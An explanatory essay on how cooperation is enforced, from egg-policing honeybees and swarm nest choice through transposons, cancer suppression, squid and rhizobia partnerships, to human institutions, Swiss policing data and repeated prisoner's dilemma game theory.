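A larger comparison by Wenseleers and Ratnieks, which Ratnieks summarises, did find an effect of relatedness. Workers policed one another in all seven species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only seven of the 34 species where they were not. In a wider sample, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14 per cent of males where relatedness favours policing and 14 per cent where it favours rearing other workers' sons.

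The saxon wasp allows a comparison within one species, because some of its queens mate once and others more than once. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp*, by Wenseleers, Badcock and colleagues, reports that 48 per cent of males were workers' sons in six colonies with a singly mated queen, where only the queen policed. The share was 4 per cent in three colonies with a multiply mated queen, where the workers policed too. This supports the relatedness theory, but the sample is small and does not fit the theory perfectly. The multiply mated queens had the equivalent of 1.99 mates, and at that number the formula predicts that workers will be almost exactly indifferent to policing. Some further benefit must have favoured policing, and greater efficiency is an obvious candidate.

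The two explanations are compatible. *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) recounts that Ratnieks's original 1988 model already implied that policing could evolve under a singly mated queen if it made the colony more productive, and could fail to evolve under a triply mated queen if it made the colony less productive. The formula therefore identifies one incentive to police, and other incentives can reinforce or outweigh it.

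### Acquiescence

Only an estimated one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 honeybee workers lays eggs, which is surprising given how much a worker would gain from a son. Kinship alone cannot explain this. Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (2008), calculate how many workers should lay if nobody policed them. The number is limited because a colony would die if all the workers laid eggs and none did other work. In a large colony, the predicted share is (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the relatedness between workers. That gives about 14 per cent if the queen has mated with one male (*r* = 0.75) and 54 per cent if she has mated with ten (*r* = 0.3).

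Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks (2004), in *When Resistance Is Useless*, proposed that policing explains the difference. If other workers eat nearly every egg that a worker lays, she gains too little from laying to make up for the work she neglects. Natural selection then favours workers that do not try to lay. Wenseleers and his colleagues named this restraint acquiescence.

Their model shows how good the police have to be. Take a colony of *n* workers in which the queen lays *q* male eggs for every one that a laying worker lays, and suppose that a share *S* of worker-laid eggs escapes. If one worker starts to lay, her sons replace a fraction *S*/*q* of the queen's sons, and each replacement gains her 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. But she stops working, so the colony rears fewer young by a fraction 1/*n*, which costs her both brothers (relatedness 1/4) and sisters (relatedness *r*). Laying is therefore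 unprofitable when

*S*/(4*q*) < (1/4 + *r*)/*n*, or *S* < (1 + 4*r*)*q*/*n*.

For honeybees the paper uses *n* = 35,000, *q* = 25 and *r* = 0.3, which makes the limit 0.16 per cent. Policing would have to remove more than 99.8 per cent of workers' eggs before every worker would do better not to lay. In hornets, which have much smaller colonies, 97.7 per cent would be enough.

Visscher's figures suggest that around 1 per cent of honeybee workers' eggs escape policing, not 0.16 per cent. At that rate, a worker in the model who laid eggs would still gain about six times as much as she lost. Policing may be more effective than his extrapolation implies, or something else may also hold workers back. For instance, honeybees attack laying workers, though *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) says that nobody knows how much difference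 this makes.

Comparison between species gives better support. In *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006), Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared nine wasp species and the honeybee, and found that a smaller proportion of workers lay eggs in species that police more effectively. Ten species is a small sample, and the correlation could have other causes. For example, the best policed species tend to have large colonies. But under the 2004 model, large colonies should have more laying workers, so size is unlikely to explain the result.

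The same study found that where the queen was present, species with more closely related workers had more laying workers, the opposite of what kinship alone would predict. In colonies that had lost their queen, where policing stops, the pattern reversed, and fewer workers laid eggs in species with more closely related workers. About 40 per cent of honeybee workers lay in such colonies, not far below the 54 per cent that theory predicts. This comparison does not isolate the effect of policing, because a colony without a queen also lacks the chemical signals by which she suppresses workers' ovaries. But the two explanations are compatible, since the signals help keep workers' ovaries inactive and policing may explain why selection has favoured workers that respond to them.

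Sanctions do not always deter. Female bee larvae can become either queens or workers, and honeybee workers control which by giving most larvae too little food to become queens. In stingless bees of the genus *Melipona*, queens are no bigger than workers and grow up in identical sealed cells, so workers cannot use food to control which larvae become queens. Up to 20 per cent of females become queens, though a colony needs only one or two a year, and the workers kill the surplus. The killing has not stopped the overproduction, presumably because workers must occasionally spare a queen, and any new queen might be the one they spare.

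In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, proper queens grow in large cells, and larvae in worker cells can cheat by becoming dwarf queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers report that dwarfs make up 86 per cent of the queens reared but head only 22 per cent of colonies. Only 0.6 per cent of the larvae in worker cells become dwarf queens. Selection can act against cheating when a sanction falls more heavily on cheats than on others, which is not the case in *Melipona*.

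### Do bees merely clear away bad eggs?

Pirk and colleagues proposed in 2004 that honeybee workers remove worker-laid eggs because many of them are not viable. If so, "policing" would be the wrong word, since removing a dead egg only cleans the nest and doesn't stop any worker from producing a male.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers reply that if bees were only removing dead eggs, they would also remove dead eggs laid by the queen, and an experiment showed that honeybees do not. They add that worker-laid eggs are generally viable, since colonies without a queen usually rear a large batch of workers' sons before dying out. If poor viability alone explained how 7 per cent of the eggs become 0.1 per cent of the adults, only about one worker-laid egg in 70 could be viable.

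The bees therefore seem to respond to who laid an egg, not to its condition. According to Visscher, Ratnieks suggested in 1995 that the queen may mark her eggs with a chemical. This would also explain why policing stops when the eggs hatch. Ratnieks and Visscher had found that workers treat larvae from queen-laid and worker-laid eggs alike.

### Lineages that escape the police

When a system relies on a mark to detect cheats, cheats that can forge the mark benefit. In the Cape honeybee of southern South Africa, some workers lay eggs that policing bees leave alone, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble a queen's. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that more than 99 per cent of the eggs Cape workers lay develop into females without fertilisation, compared with under 1 per cent in ordinary honeybees. This happens because two nuclei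 in the egg fuse and restore the double set of genes. A Cape worker can therefore produce daughters that are nearly genetic copies of her and can do the same.

Since 1990 such workers have invaded colonies of a neighbouring subspecies on a large scale. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* describes how the invaders develop active ovaries and a queen-like scent, the host colony loses its own queen, and the intruders' offspring gradually take over until the colony dies. The invasion destroys thousands of colonies a year and has spread over about 275,000 square kilometres. All the parasites in the host's range carry the genetic signature of one ancestral worker. Once that worker could evade policing, all its descendants could too, as with the copied minds in the previous section.

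Other bees evade policing with less damage. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen and stopped policing. The eggs survive there, but only because the colony is already dying.

### How a swarm chooses a home

Unlike policing, which deals with a conflict of interest, choosing a nest involves little conflict, since the swarm has one queen and all its members need a dry, safe place to live. The swarm's problem is a lack of information. When a honeybee colony divides, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, and the swarm hangs from a branch while scouts search the area for nest sites. According to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*, most of the bees never visit any of the sites and most scouts visit only one, yet swarms consistently agree on the best one.

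A scout that has found a site returns and performs the waggle dance, a run whose angle and length indicate the site's direction and distance. She dances more intensely for a better site and so attracts more followers, who inspect it themselves and may dance for it too. *The neglected bee trees*, which describes swarms near a German forest, notes that every scout stops dancing after a time, however good her site is. Support for a poor site therefore fades unless new bees keep dancing for it.

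Scouts committed to one site may also give stop signals to bees dancing for another. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* shows that, in foraging bees, a single signal usually causes only a brief pause, but signals add up. After several, the dancer stops dancing and becomes uncommitted. The swarm has decided when the number of bees committed to the same site reaches a threshold called the quorum. This takes hours or days, and then the whole swarm takes off.

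*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* expresses this as an equation for *x*ᵢ, the proportion of scouts committed to site *i*:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = γᵢ*x*ᵤ − αᵢ*x*ᵢ + ρᵢ*x*ᵤ*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ Σⱼ βⱼᵢ*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵤ is the proportion of scouts still uncommitted. The four terms represent, in order, scouts discovering the site on their own, scouts losing interest, dancers recruiting scouts, and scouts giving up after stop signals from supporters of rival sites.

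In the equation, stop signals help a swarm choose between two equally good sites when one has a small lead. The signals remove the same number of bees from both camps, because that number depends on how often members of the two camps meet. But the freed bees can be recruited again, and the camp with more dancers recruits more of them. If stop signals are frequent enough, the lead grows until one site reaches the quorum. Without them, bees that find the sites independently keep adding equally to both camps, so the lead shrinks and the swarm stays divided.

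*Temnothorax* ants decide by a similar process with different signals. A scout leads one nestmate at a time to the site she has found, and she waits longer before fetching another if the site is poorer. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* reports that once the number of scouts at a site passes a threshold, the ants switch to carrying their nestmates there, which is faster. No individual in either species needs to compare all the sites or give an order.

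### How much of this is governance?

On the functional reading, these colonies govern themselves, because the swarm reaches a joint result and the egg-policing bees settle a conflict in a way that keeps the colony working. Their policing also resembles human policing in that the bees detect offending eggs, impose a loss on whoever laid them, and make the offence less worthwhile. Ratnieks compares this effect to a patrolling British constable, whose presence deters crime.

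The comparison with human policing holds only over evolutionary time. A burglar who sees a constable goes home because he thinks about being caught. A honeybee worker can refrain from laying eggs without knowing that they would be destroyed, or even being able to learn, because she descends from bees that put their effort into work. Some insects restrain individuals directly. In the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, workers end a nestmate's attempt to overthrow the breeding female by seizing the challenger and holding her spread-eagled. Honeybees destroy the egg but leave the worker that laid it free to lay another.

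Policing also doesn't require any bee to know a rule. Ratnieks and Wenseleers define acquiescence as complying with "the social norms of the group", but this can only be meant functionally, since a bee can eat eggs that lack a certain smell without expecting anything of the bee that laid them. If policing workers eat one of the queen's eggs by mistake, she has no one to appeal to and can only lay another.

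The colony also has no way to amend its own rules. Its behaviour can change quickly with circumstances. Saxon wasps police in some colonies and not in others, and honeybees stop policing when their queen has died. But selection produced those responses, and the workers cannot collectively decide to adopt different ones. Similarly, a swarm can abandon a site that it favoured a few hours earlier, but the bees cannot use their dances to propose a larger quorum.

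## Does enforcement mean the same thing in genomes, cells and partnerships between species?

Worker honeybees that eat one another's eggs are sisters or half-sisters, so a policing bee benefits partly through her relatives. Biologists also describe enforcement between a bean plant and the bacteria in its roots, and among the different genes in a genome, though these have no such family tie. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, argue that cooperation at every level of life, from genomes to human societies, often relies on mechanisms that suppress selfish behaviour. They think these mechanisms matter most in alliances of unrelated members, where members can't pass on their genes by making sacrifices for a partner.

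### A definition for genes and people alike

For Ågren and colleagues, an action counts as enforcement if it evolved at least partly because it curbs selfishness among cooperating partners. A trait is selfish if having more of it raises its owner's reproductive success and lowers that of others. To make this exact, they take one member of an alliance and ask how much selfishness it experiences. Partner *i* has selfishness *z*ᵢ, and the weight βᵢ measures how much that partner's behaviour matters to the member. Both may depend on *a*, the member's investment in enforcement. The selfishness it experiences is

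*y*(*a*) = Σ βᵢ(*a*)*z*ᵢ(*a*)

and the investment enforces cooperation if raising *a* lowers *y*.

Suppose a member deals equally with two partners whose selfishness is 0.2 and 0.8. The average selfishness it experiences is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. With partner choice, it could shift its dealings so that four-fifths are with the less selfish partner, which lowers the average to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 without changing either partner. With partner manipulation, it could keep the equal split but make the second partner half as selfish, which lowers the average to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30. Doing both would lower it to 0.24.

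The formula measures only what the enforcer experiences, and the enforcer may also be selfish. Ågren and colleagues point out that a selfish host also benefits from choosing cooperative partners, so their definition does not distinguish enforcement from domination. Coercion can also work against cooperation. *The evolution of manipulative cheating* models cheats that manipulate others into helping them.

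The evolutionary part of the definition also matters, because it excludes side effects. Belcher, Madgwick and colleagues (2022), in *Developmental constraints enforce altruism and avert the tragedy of the commons*, varied the make-up of groups of a social microbe and expected cooperation to collapse when relatedness was low. It did not, because a mechanism that prevents errors in the microbe's multicellular development also enforced cooperation. The mechanism lowers *y*, but if it evolved only to prevent errors, Ågren and colleagues would call it a by-product. A biologist applying their definition therefore has to know something about a mechanism's history as well as its effect.

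One of their models, of molecules copying themselves inside a primitive cell, shows when enforcement can evolve. Each molecule can make extra copies at the others' expense, or give up some copying to block the extra copies. Sharing a cell does little to restrain the molecules. If their average relatedness is *R*, selfishness settles at 1 − *R*, so unrelated molecules are as selfish as possible. But sharing a cell is enough to favour blocking, which spreads as long as it uses up less copying than it prevents. Without the benefit that blocking brings to the whole cell, it could spread only if *R* were greater than 1, which is impossible. In this model, enforcement needs a shared interest to protect. Males competing for a mate have no such interest, and Ågren and colleagues see little prospect of enforcement between them.

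### Genomes and bodies

The P element is a transposon, a stretch of DNA that spreads by inserting itself at new places in its host's genome. Biologists noticed it in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in the 1970s, because crosses between males with it and females without it produced defective offspring. In less than 40 years, American populations of the fly evolved to silence it with small RNA molecules. The P element has recently entered a second species, *Drosophila simulans*, where it causes sterility and deformities, and several strains already seem able to silence it.

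This shows that genomes can evolve enforcement quickly, but not that they need it to survive. Natural selection also removes flies that carry too many transposons, and that might be enough to keep transposons in check. Davies, Ågren and Foster (2026), in *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution*, tested this idea in a model where transposons can evolve to copy faster. They found that the outcome depends on whether transposons replicate "publicly", by making an enzyme that copies any member of their family, or "privately", by copying only themselves.

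A simplified version of the argument uses Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours an act if *rB* > *C*, where *B* is the benefit to the recipient, *r* is the actor's relatedness to it and *C* is the actor's loss of fitness. Consider a transposon that makes one extra copy, so that *B* = 1. Let *u* be the usual rate of copying per generation. When copying and selection are in balance, each additional transposon lowers the host's relative fitness by *u*. The parent transposon shares a host with its offspring for two generations on average, because sexual reproduction separates them with probability 1/2 each generation, so *C* = 2*u*. A private transposon always copies itself, so *r* = 1 and selection favours faster copying as long as *u* < 1/2. A public transposon in a genome with *n* family members has only a 1/*n* chance of copying itself, so *r* = 1/*n* and selection favours faster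 copying only while *u* < 1/(2*n*).

When a genome holds 50 copies of a transposon, a public transposon stops benefiting from faster copying at a rate of 0.01, while a private one continues to benefit up to 0.5. Typical copying rates in nature are between 0.00001 and 0.001. In the simulations, public transposons stabilized, and some became free riders that contributed nothing to the family's copying. Private transposons copied themselves faster and faster until the host population died out. Only active suppression by the host prevented this, not the harm transposons do to their hosts or the parasites that exploit transposons.

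The model gives strong reason to think that enforcement is necessary against private transposons, which are extremely common. The case is weaker for the P element, which belongs to the group of DNA transposons that Davies and colleagues use as their example of public replication. On their account, it would tend to limit itself. Silencing the P element spares the flies much harm, but they might avoid extinction even without silencing.

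Enforcement in animal bodies works against cancer, in which a mutant cell multiplies at the expense of the body. Many precancerous cells kill themselves, because cells have evolved to self-destruct in response to damaged DNA or runaway division. Humans have a single copy of the tumour-suppressing gene TP53, while elephants have several. Elephant cells with damaged DNA self-destruct at a much higher rate than human ones, which may explain why elephants die of cancer less often despite their far larger bodies.

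Ågren and colleagues calculate how large early animals had to be before selection favoured the self-destruction of cancerous cells. If each cell division has a chance μ of producing a fatal cancer, an animal of *n* cells avoids cancer with a probability of about e^(−μ*n*). They estimate μ at 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ for early animals, partly by guessing what share of mutations cause cancer. At that rate, an animal of ten million cells would have a 67 per cent chance of dying of cancer. If 90 per cent of its cancerous cells destroyed themselves, the risk would fall to 10 per cent. Selection starts to favour self-destruction once μ*n* exceeds the fraction by which it reduces the animal's reproductive success. If full suppression reduced that success by 5 per cent, selection would favour it in animals of more than about 450,000 cells.

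In this case the same cell misbehaves, detects the fault and kills itself. This is possible because the genes for self-destruction survive in its neighbours, which are clones. The immune system provides enforcement from outside the cell, but it can fail. A facial tumour spreads from one Tasmanian devil to another, apparently because the animals vary too little in the genes that help the immune system to recognise foreign tissue.

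### Partners of different species

Legumes such as soybeans house bacteria called rhizobia in nodules on their roots. The plant feeds the bacteria, which convert nitrogen into a form the plant can use. Conversion takes a lot of energy, so a strain that did less of it for the same food would have more energy for its own growth. *Sharing the sandbox* (Bruger and Waters, 2015) reports that plants respond to poor performance by restricting the flow of oxygen and nutrients. *Microbial Primer* says the plant cuts off supplies to whole nodules. If the plant can't distinguish strains within a nodule, an unproductive strain that shares one with a productive strain might escape the sanction.

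According to both reviews, bacteria probably do not often enforce cooperation on one another. Bruger and Waters explain that policing burdens the cells that do it and may harm their relatives. They describe an exception in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, where cells that respond to a shared chemical signal produce both cyanide and enzymes that help the whole group feed. Some cells that ignore the signal cannot make the compounds that protect against the cyanide. But kinship explains most cooperation among bacteria, because a dividing cell soon surrounds itself with copies. Ågren and colleagues accept this, so their claim that enforcement is central "at every level" does not mean it is the main cause of cooperation at every level.

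The bobtail squid houses a glowing bacterium, *Vibrio fischeri*, in a light organ. Biologists think the light hides the squid's shadow in moonlight. Each generation of squid collects its bacteria from the sea rather than inheriting them. Glowing uses energy, and a single mutation can stop a bacterium from glowing. The squid has several mechanisms that keep other species out of the organ and favour glowing bacteria, including enzymes that harm dark ones.

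In the model that Ågren and colleagues built for this partnership, a bacterium loses 0.25 of its reproductive success by glowing. A squid with no light has a 0.75 chance of being eaten, which also kills its bacteria. But most bacteria in a squid are unrelated, so this risk gives each one little reason to glow. With relatedness of 0.1, the risk counts for only 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, and a bacterium does better by staying dark. If the squid enforces at a level *a* between 0 and 1, where full enforcement stops a dark bacterium from reproducing at all, staying dark is better only while 0.25 − *a* − 0.075(1 − *a*) is positive. This is true when *a* is below 0.19, so about a fifth of full enforcement is enough to make glowing worthwhile. The numbers are assumptions, but they show how a host could obtain cooperation from unrelated bacteria that would otherwise have little reason to cooperate.

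The squid's own incentive to enforce depends on how many of its bacteria cheat. If full enforcement lowers its fitness by 0.05, investing more benefits the squid only when over 7 per cent of its bacteria would be dark, since 0.05/0.75 is about 0.07. When nearly all of them glow, enforcement brings no benefit and may decline until dark bacteria spread again. Ågren and colleagues expect that new mutations, and dark bacteria arriving from the sea, keep the real squid's defences in use.

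Figs provide evidence that the strength of enforcement matters in nature. Fig wasps lay their eggs in figs, and if a wasp does not pollinate the fig, the tree can drop it with the larvae inside. In fig species that drop unpollinated figs more readily, the wasps pollinate more often. This is a correlation, but it resembles the one among social insects, where fewer workers lay eggs in species with more effective policing.

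### A dispute about the word

Engelhardt and Taborsky (2020), in *Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful for understanding evolutionary mechanisms of cooperation*, agree that enforcement is central to cooperation but object to this use of the term. They argue that in everyday language, enforcement means that an actor manipulates another by force, for its own benefit and at the other's expense. They also think it essential to distinguish obtaining cooperation by harming others from obtaining it by helping them.

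In *Reply to: Broad definitions of enforcement are unhelpful* (2020), Ågren, Davies and Foster find no merit in either point. On the first, they answer that the everyday definition is so vague that it would include predators and parasites. This criticism is fair, since a parasite such as a tapeworm doesn't enforce anything. On the second, they give the example of a host that can increase its share of helpful microbes by feeding them, poisoning unhelpful ones or doing both, and the effect on cooperation can be exactly the same. The formula doesn't distinguish between these methods either. In the example with two partners, *y* falls to 0.32 whether the member gave more to the first or less to the second.

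The reply shows that harm and help can have equivalent effects on cooperation, but not that they are equivalent in other respects, such as the resources they require. A host with 100 partners, 98 of them cooperative, has to reward 98 but punish only two. As cooperation spreads, rewards take more resources and punishments take fewer. Anyone designing an enforcement system, or predicting which kind will last, needs the distinction that Engelhardt and Taborsky ask for.

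The broad definition also makes the 2019 claim easier to satisfy. The review's examples of enforcement include bumblebees that abandon plants with too little nectar, and flowers whose thick walls stop insects from stealing nectar through the side. Few people would call changing bakeries or locking a door enforcement. The review establishes that living things very often have some means of limiting their partners' selfishness. Whether they often police or punish those partners is a narrower question, and the evidence from bacteria suggests that the answer varies.

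Ågren and colleagues compare the dispute to an older one. In *Gene-Juggling* (1979), the philosopher Mary Midgley attacked the biologist Richard Dawkins's talk of selfish genes, arguing that genes have no motives and so can be neither selfish nor unselfish. Dawkins replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* (1981) that biologists define selfishness by its effects and not by motives. That answers the charge that calling genes selfish is false or meaningless. Biologists have kept extending the word, most recently in *The selfish ribosome* (2026), which applies it to the machinery that builds proteins.

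But even when a word has been given a technical definition, readers may draw conclusions that depend on its ordinary meaning, so Midgley's worry has some force. We can't infer from selfish genes that people are selfish at heart. Nor can we infer from a squid "enforcing" cooperation whether the bacteria have done wrong or whether the squid treats them fairly. "Enforcement" means the same thing in genomes, cells and partnerships between species as long as it refers to an effect on selfishness and the history of that effect. The stricter sense of upholding a rule doesn't apply to these systems, because none of them has a rule that anyone could consult.

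### What human institutions add

Social scientists disagree about what an institution is, so how much enforcement by a squid has in common with enforcement by a police force depends partly on the definition used. The economist Douglass North, in *Institutions* (1991), defines institutions as "humanly devised constraints" on political, economic and social interaction. The word "humanly" excludes other species by definition, but "devised" also points to a real difference, since people can state a rule, notice that it works badly and draft another.

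Another economist, Masahiko Aoki, in *Toward a Comparative Institutional Analysis* (2001), treats an institution as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that lasts because nobody gains by departing from it alone. This seems to fit the squid and its bacteria much better, because when the squid enforces strongly enough, a bacterium does worse if it stops producing light. But Aoki also requires shared beliefs about how others will behave, which the bacteria don't have.

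In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined why some institutions last. She studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation channels for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a family could send only as many cows to the common pasture as it could feed through the winter. Ostrom derived eight design principles from such cases. In the institutions that lasted, the users and the resource have clear boundaries, and the rules suit local conditions. People affected by the rules can help change them. Monitors answer to the users, sanctions start small and increase, and there are cheap ways to settle disputes. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise, and larger systems are organised in layers.

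Some of these principles have biological counterparts. The squid's light organ has a boundary that keeps most species out, and the legume adjusts its supplies to what each nodule produces, which serves as monitoring. Life also has layers, with genes inside cells and cells inside bodies. The principles about participation have no counterpart, because neither rhizobia nor bees can change the rules they live under.

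| System | Who detects selfishness | Who sanctions | Who gains | Can the members change the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P element in fruit flies | The fly's small RNA molecules | The same molecules, by silencing the element | The rest of the genome | No, only mutation and selection can |
| Tumour suppression | The damaged cell, or the immune system | The cell itself, or the immune system | The body's other cells | No, only mutation and selection can |
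| Legumes and rhizobia | The plant | The plant, by cutting supplies | The plant and productive bacteria | No, only mutation and selection can |
| Squid and *Vibrio* | The squid | The squid, by harming dark bacteria | The squid and glowing bacteria | No, only mutation and selection can |
| Village pasture | Neighbours and appointed monitors | The village, usually with fines | Families that use the pasture | Yes, at a meeting |
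| Modern police | Victims, witnesses and police | Police and courts | Residents in general | Yes, through legislation |

The human rows also differ in timing. Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014) point out in *Sanctions as honest signals* that people pay for police and courts before anyone has cheated, which makes the threat visible. In their model, members of five-person groups can contribute to a common project, and one taxpayer is enough to give a group an institution that punishes those who don't. The population settles into a mix of taxpayers, who also contribute, and opportunists, who pay no tax and contribute only if they can see that an institution exists. About 77 per cent become opportunists, but about 73 per cent of groups still contain a taxpayer and so cooperate fully. Opportunists respond to a threat they have seen, whereas rhizobia and honeybees become more cooperative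 only over generations of selection.

Some comparisons between cells and human organizations don't involve cheating. *How much regulation do we need from genomes to society?* (Yang, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) counts regulators, the parts whose main job is to adjust how other parts interact. In a cell these are regulatory genes, which can keep two proteins that work badly together from being present at the same time. In a company they are managers. If every part can interact with every other, the number of possible conflicts grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, so doubling the workforce roughly quadruples the need for regulators. If the system is divided into compartments, such as departments, that need grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts.

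The data broadly fit the model. Bacteria have few internal compartments, and the number of their regulatory genes scales with genome size to the power 1.65 in smaller cells and 1.37 in the largest. In larger and more modular systems, including human organisations, regulation grows in proportion to size or more slowly. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) proposes a similar analogy between gene regulation and economic institutions. These results support the functional reading of governance, since the same simple model makes predictions about both bacteria and companies. But they measure the amount of regulation, not whether those subject to it have any say.

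### Do human police fit the theory?

Biological theories of policing can be tested on people. In *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, Kümmerli (2011) derived three predictions. Members of more closely related groups should cheat less even without policing, these groups should need less policing, and more policing should reduce cheating. Kümmerli compared the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which run separate police forces under one criminal code, using registered crimes per head as a measure of cheating and police spending per head as a measure of policing.

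Relatedness was harder to measure, so Kümmerli instead used an index of similarity based on a canton's population and its proportion of foreigners. Small cantons with few foreigners scored highest. He reasoned that humans evolved in small groups of relatives and may still respond to similarity as if it indicated kinship.

The first two predictions held in all three years he studied. In 2009, the correlation between similarity and crime was −0.81 after adjusting for police spending, and the correlation between similarity and police spending was −0.54. At the extremes, Geneva had 141 registered crimes per thousand residents and spent 794 francs a head on police, while Appenzell Innerrhoden had 27 crimes per thousand and spent 242 francs.

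The third prediction seemed to fail at first, because cantons that spent more on police had more crime (a correlation of 0.70). Kümmerli's explanation is that crime leads governments to hire police, so he looked instead at changes in spending and crime between 2005 and 2007. Crime fell on average by 3.6 per thousand residents in the 16 cantons that raised spending, and rose by 1.8 per thousand in the six that cut it. This fits the prediction, but the evidence is thin, because the difference between the groups was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the expected direction alone.

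Kümmerli warns that correlations cannot establish causes, but a more basic problem is that the index does not measure relatedness. Populous cantons with many foreigners also tend to contain cities, which have more shops to rob, more visitors and more nightlife. Because the index combines population and foreign residents, it also cannot show which of them matters. Kümmerli suggests that people in small, homogeneous cantons may behave better because they expect to meet again and care about their reputations, which would not require kinship. The study shows that Swiss crime and policing follow a pattern like the one biologists expect in insects, but not that the cause is the same.

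### Who polices the police?

Reputation is central to the model by Mohlin and colleagues, in which enforcers police one another. Its population consists of producers and enforcers. Pairs of producers can cooperate, each giving up *c*, or cheat. An enforcer taxes each pair at a rate τ and can punish cheats, in which case the cheat loses *p* and the enforcer loses *v*. Enforcers then meet in pairs, and each may attack the other to seize its taxes. An enforcer that is attacked loses *l*.

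An enforcer can pay a fee *f* to learn what its clients did and which other enforcers are in good standing. To stay in good standing, it must punish every cheat and no cooperator, and attack only enforcers in bad standing. An enforcer that breaks these rules faces attack for a set number of rounds. Cooperation can then sustain itself if *l* is more than twice *f* and more than twice *v*, if *p* > (1 − τ)*c*, and if enforcers expect to keep meeting for long enough. This means enforcers must lose more from fighting each other than from doing their job properly, and cheats must lose more from punishment than they gain from cheating after tax.

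A bad equilibrium is also always possible, in which enforcers collect taxes, never punish and always attack one another. With the paper's main parameter values, and ignoring the cost of punishing, producers earn 3.5 per round in the good equilibrium and 1.4 in the bad one. Enforcers make up about 28 per cent of the population in the good equilibrium, compared with 9 per cent in the bad one, because there is more wealth to tax. Everyone is better off in the good equilibrium, but no individual can move the population there alone.

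Enforcers can discipline one another without protecting cooperation among producers. Mohlin and colleagues also tested a code that requires enforcers to respect one another but ignores how they treat producers. When this was the only code available, it spread among the enforcers, and most producers cheated. When it competed with the code that protects cooperation, the protective code won under the main set of parameter values, but under harsher ones cheating remained slightly more common than cooperation. The researchers see their mechanism in the Sicilian mafia and in Californian prison gangs, whose members enforce deals among criminals and punish colleagues who break the organisation's rules. Even with this internal discipline, such groups can exploit the people they protect.

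The model requires enforcers that can recognise one another, keep track of reputations and meet repeatedly, but it does not require language or a human sense of justice. The plasmids described by Kentzoglanakis and colleagues lack these abilities. Each plasmid helps make an inhibitor that slows the copying of all of them, and a mutant that still produces the inhibitor but responds to it less will outbreed its neighbours. Other plasmids don't single out the mutant for punishment, but its spread is limited because bacteria overloaded with such plasmids grow more slowly and lose out to other bacteria. A squid is even less constrained, because no other squid will attack it for treating its bacteria badly.

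## What does the theory of coordination require of its players?

The requirement that enforcers recognise one another and meet repeatedly comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. This definition leaves open what a player is, and a payoff can be money, offspring or progress towards any goal. Players need not measure their payoffs in the same units, so a colony of bacteria can play a game with the monkey it lives in.

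### Temptation and guesswork

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts the economist Robert Sugden's example, in which two academics swap houses for a sabbatical. Each hopes to find their own house in good condition, but would find it easier to leave the other's in a mess. The table gives your payoff, using the traditional numbers that also appear in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).

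| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | *R* = 3 | *S* = 0 |
| You defect | *T* = 5 | *P* = 1 |

If the other academic looks after your house, you get 5 by leaving a mess and 3 by tidying up. If they leave a mess, you get 1 by doing the same and 0 by tidying up. Each of you does better by defecting whatever the other does, so you both end up with 1 when you could both have had 3. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing only their own action.

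In a pure coordination game, the players' interests align, so none is tempted to defect. For example, two friends want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's but have no way to contact each other. Each gets 1 if they choose the same restaurant and 0 if they don't. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, and the friends cannot choose between the two by reasoning, because each should go wherever the other is going.

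### When the future makes cooperation worthwhile

Suppose the academics swap houses every summer, and each follows a strategy of permanent punishment, looking after the other's house until the other leaves a mess, then leaving a mess every year. Let δ be the weight a player gives to a payoff one round later, compared with the same payoff now. It covers both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round.

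A player who always cooperates gets *R* in every round, which is worth *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If δ is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. If δ is 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 5.25. The threat is credible because once one player switches to permanent defection, the other can do no better than defect too.

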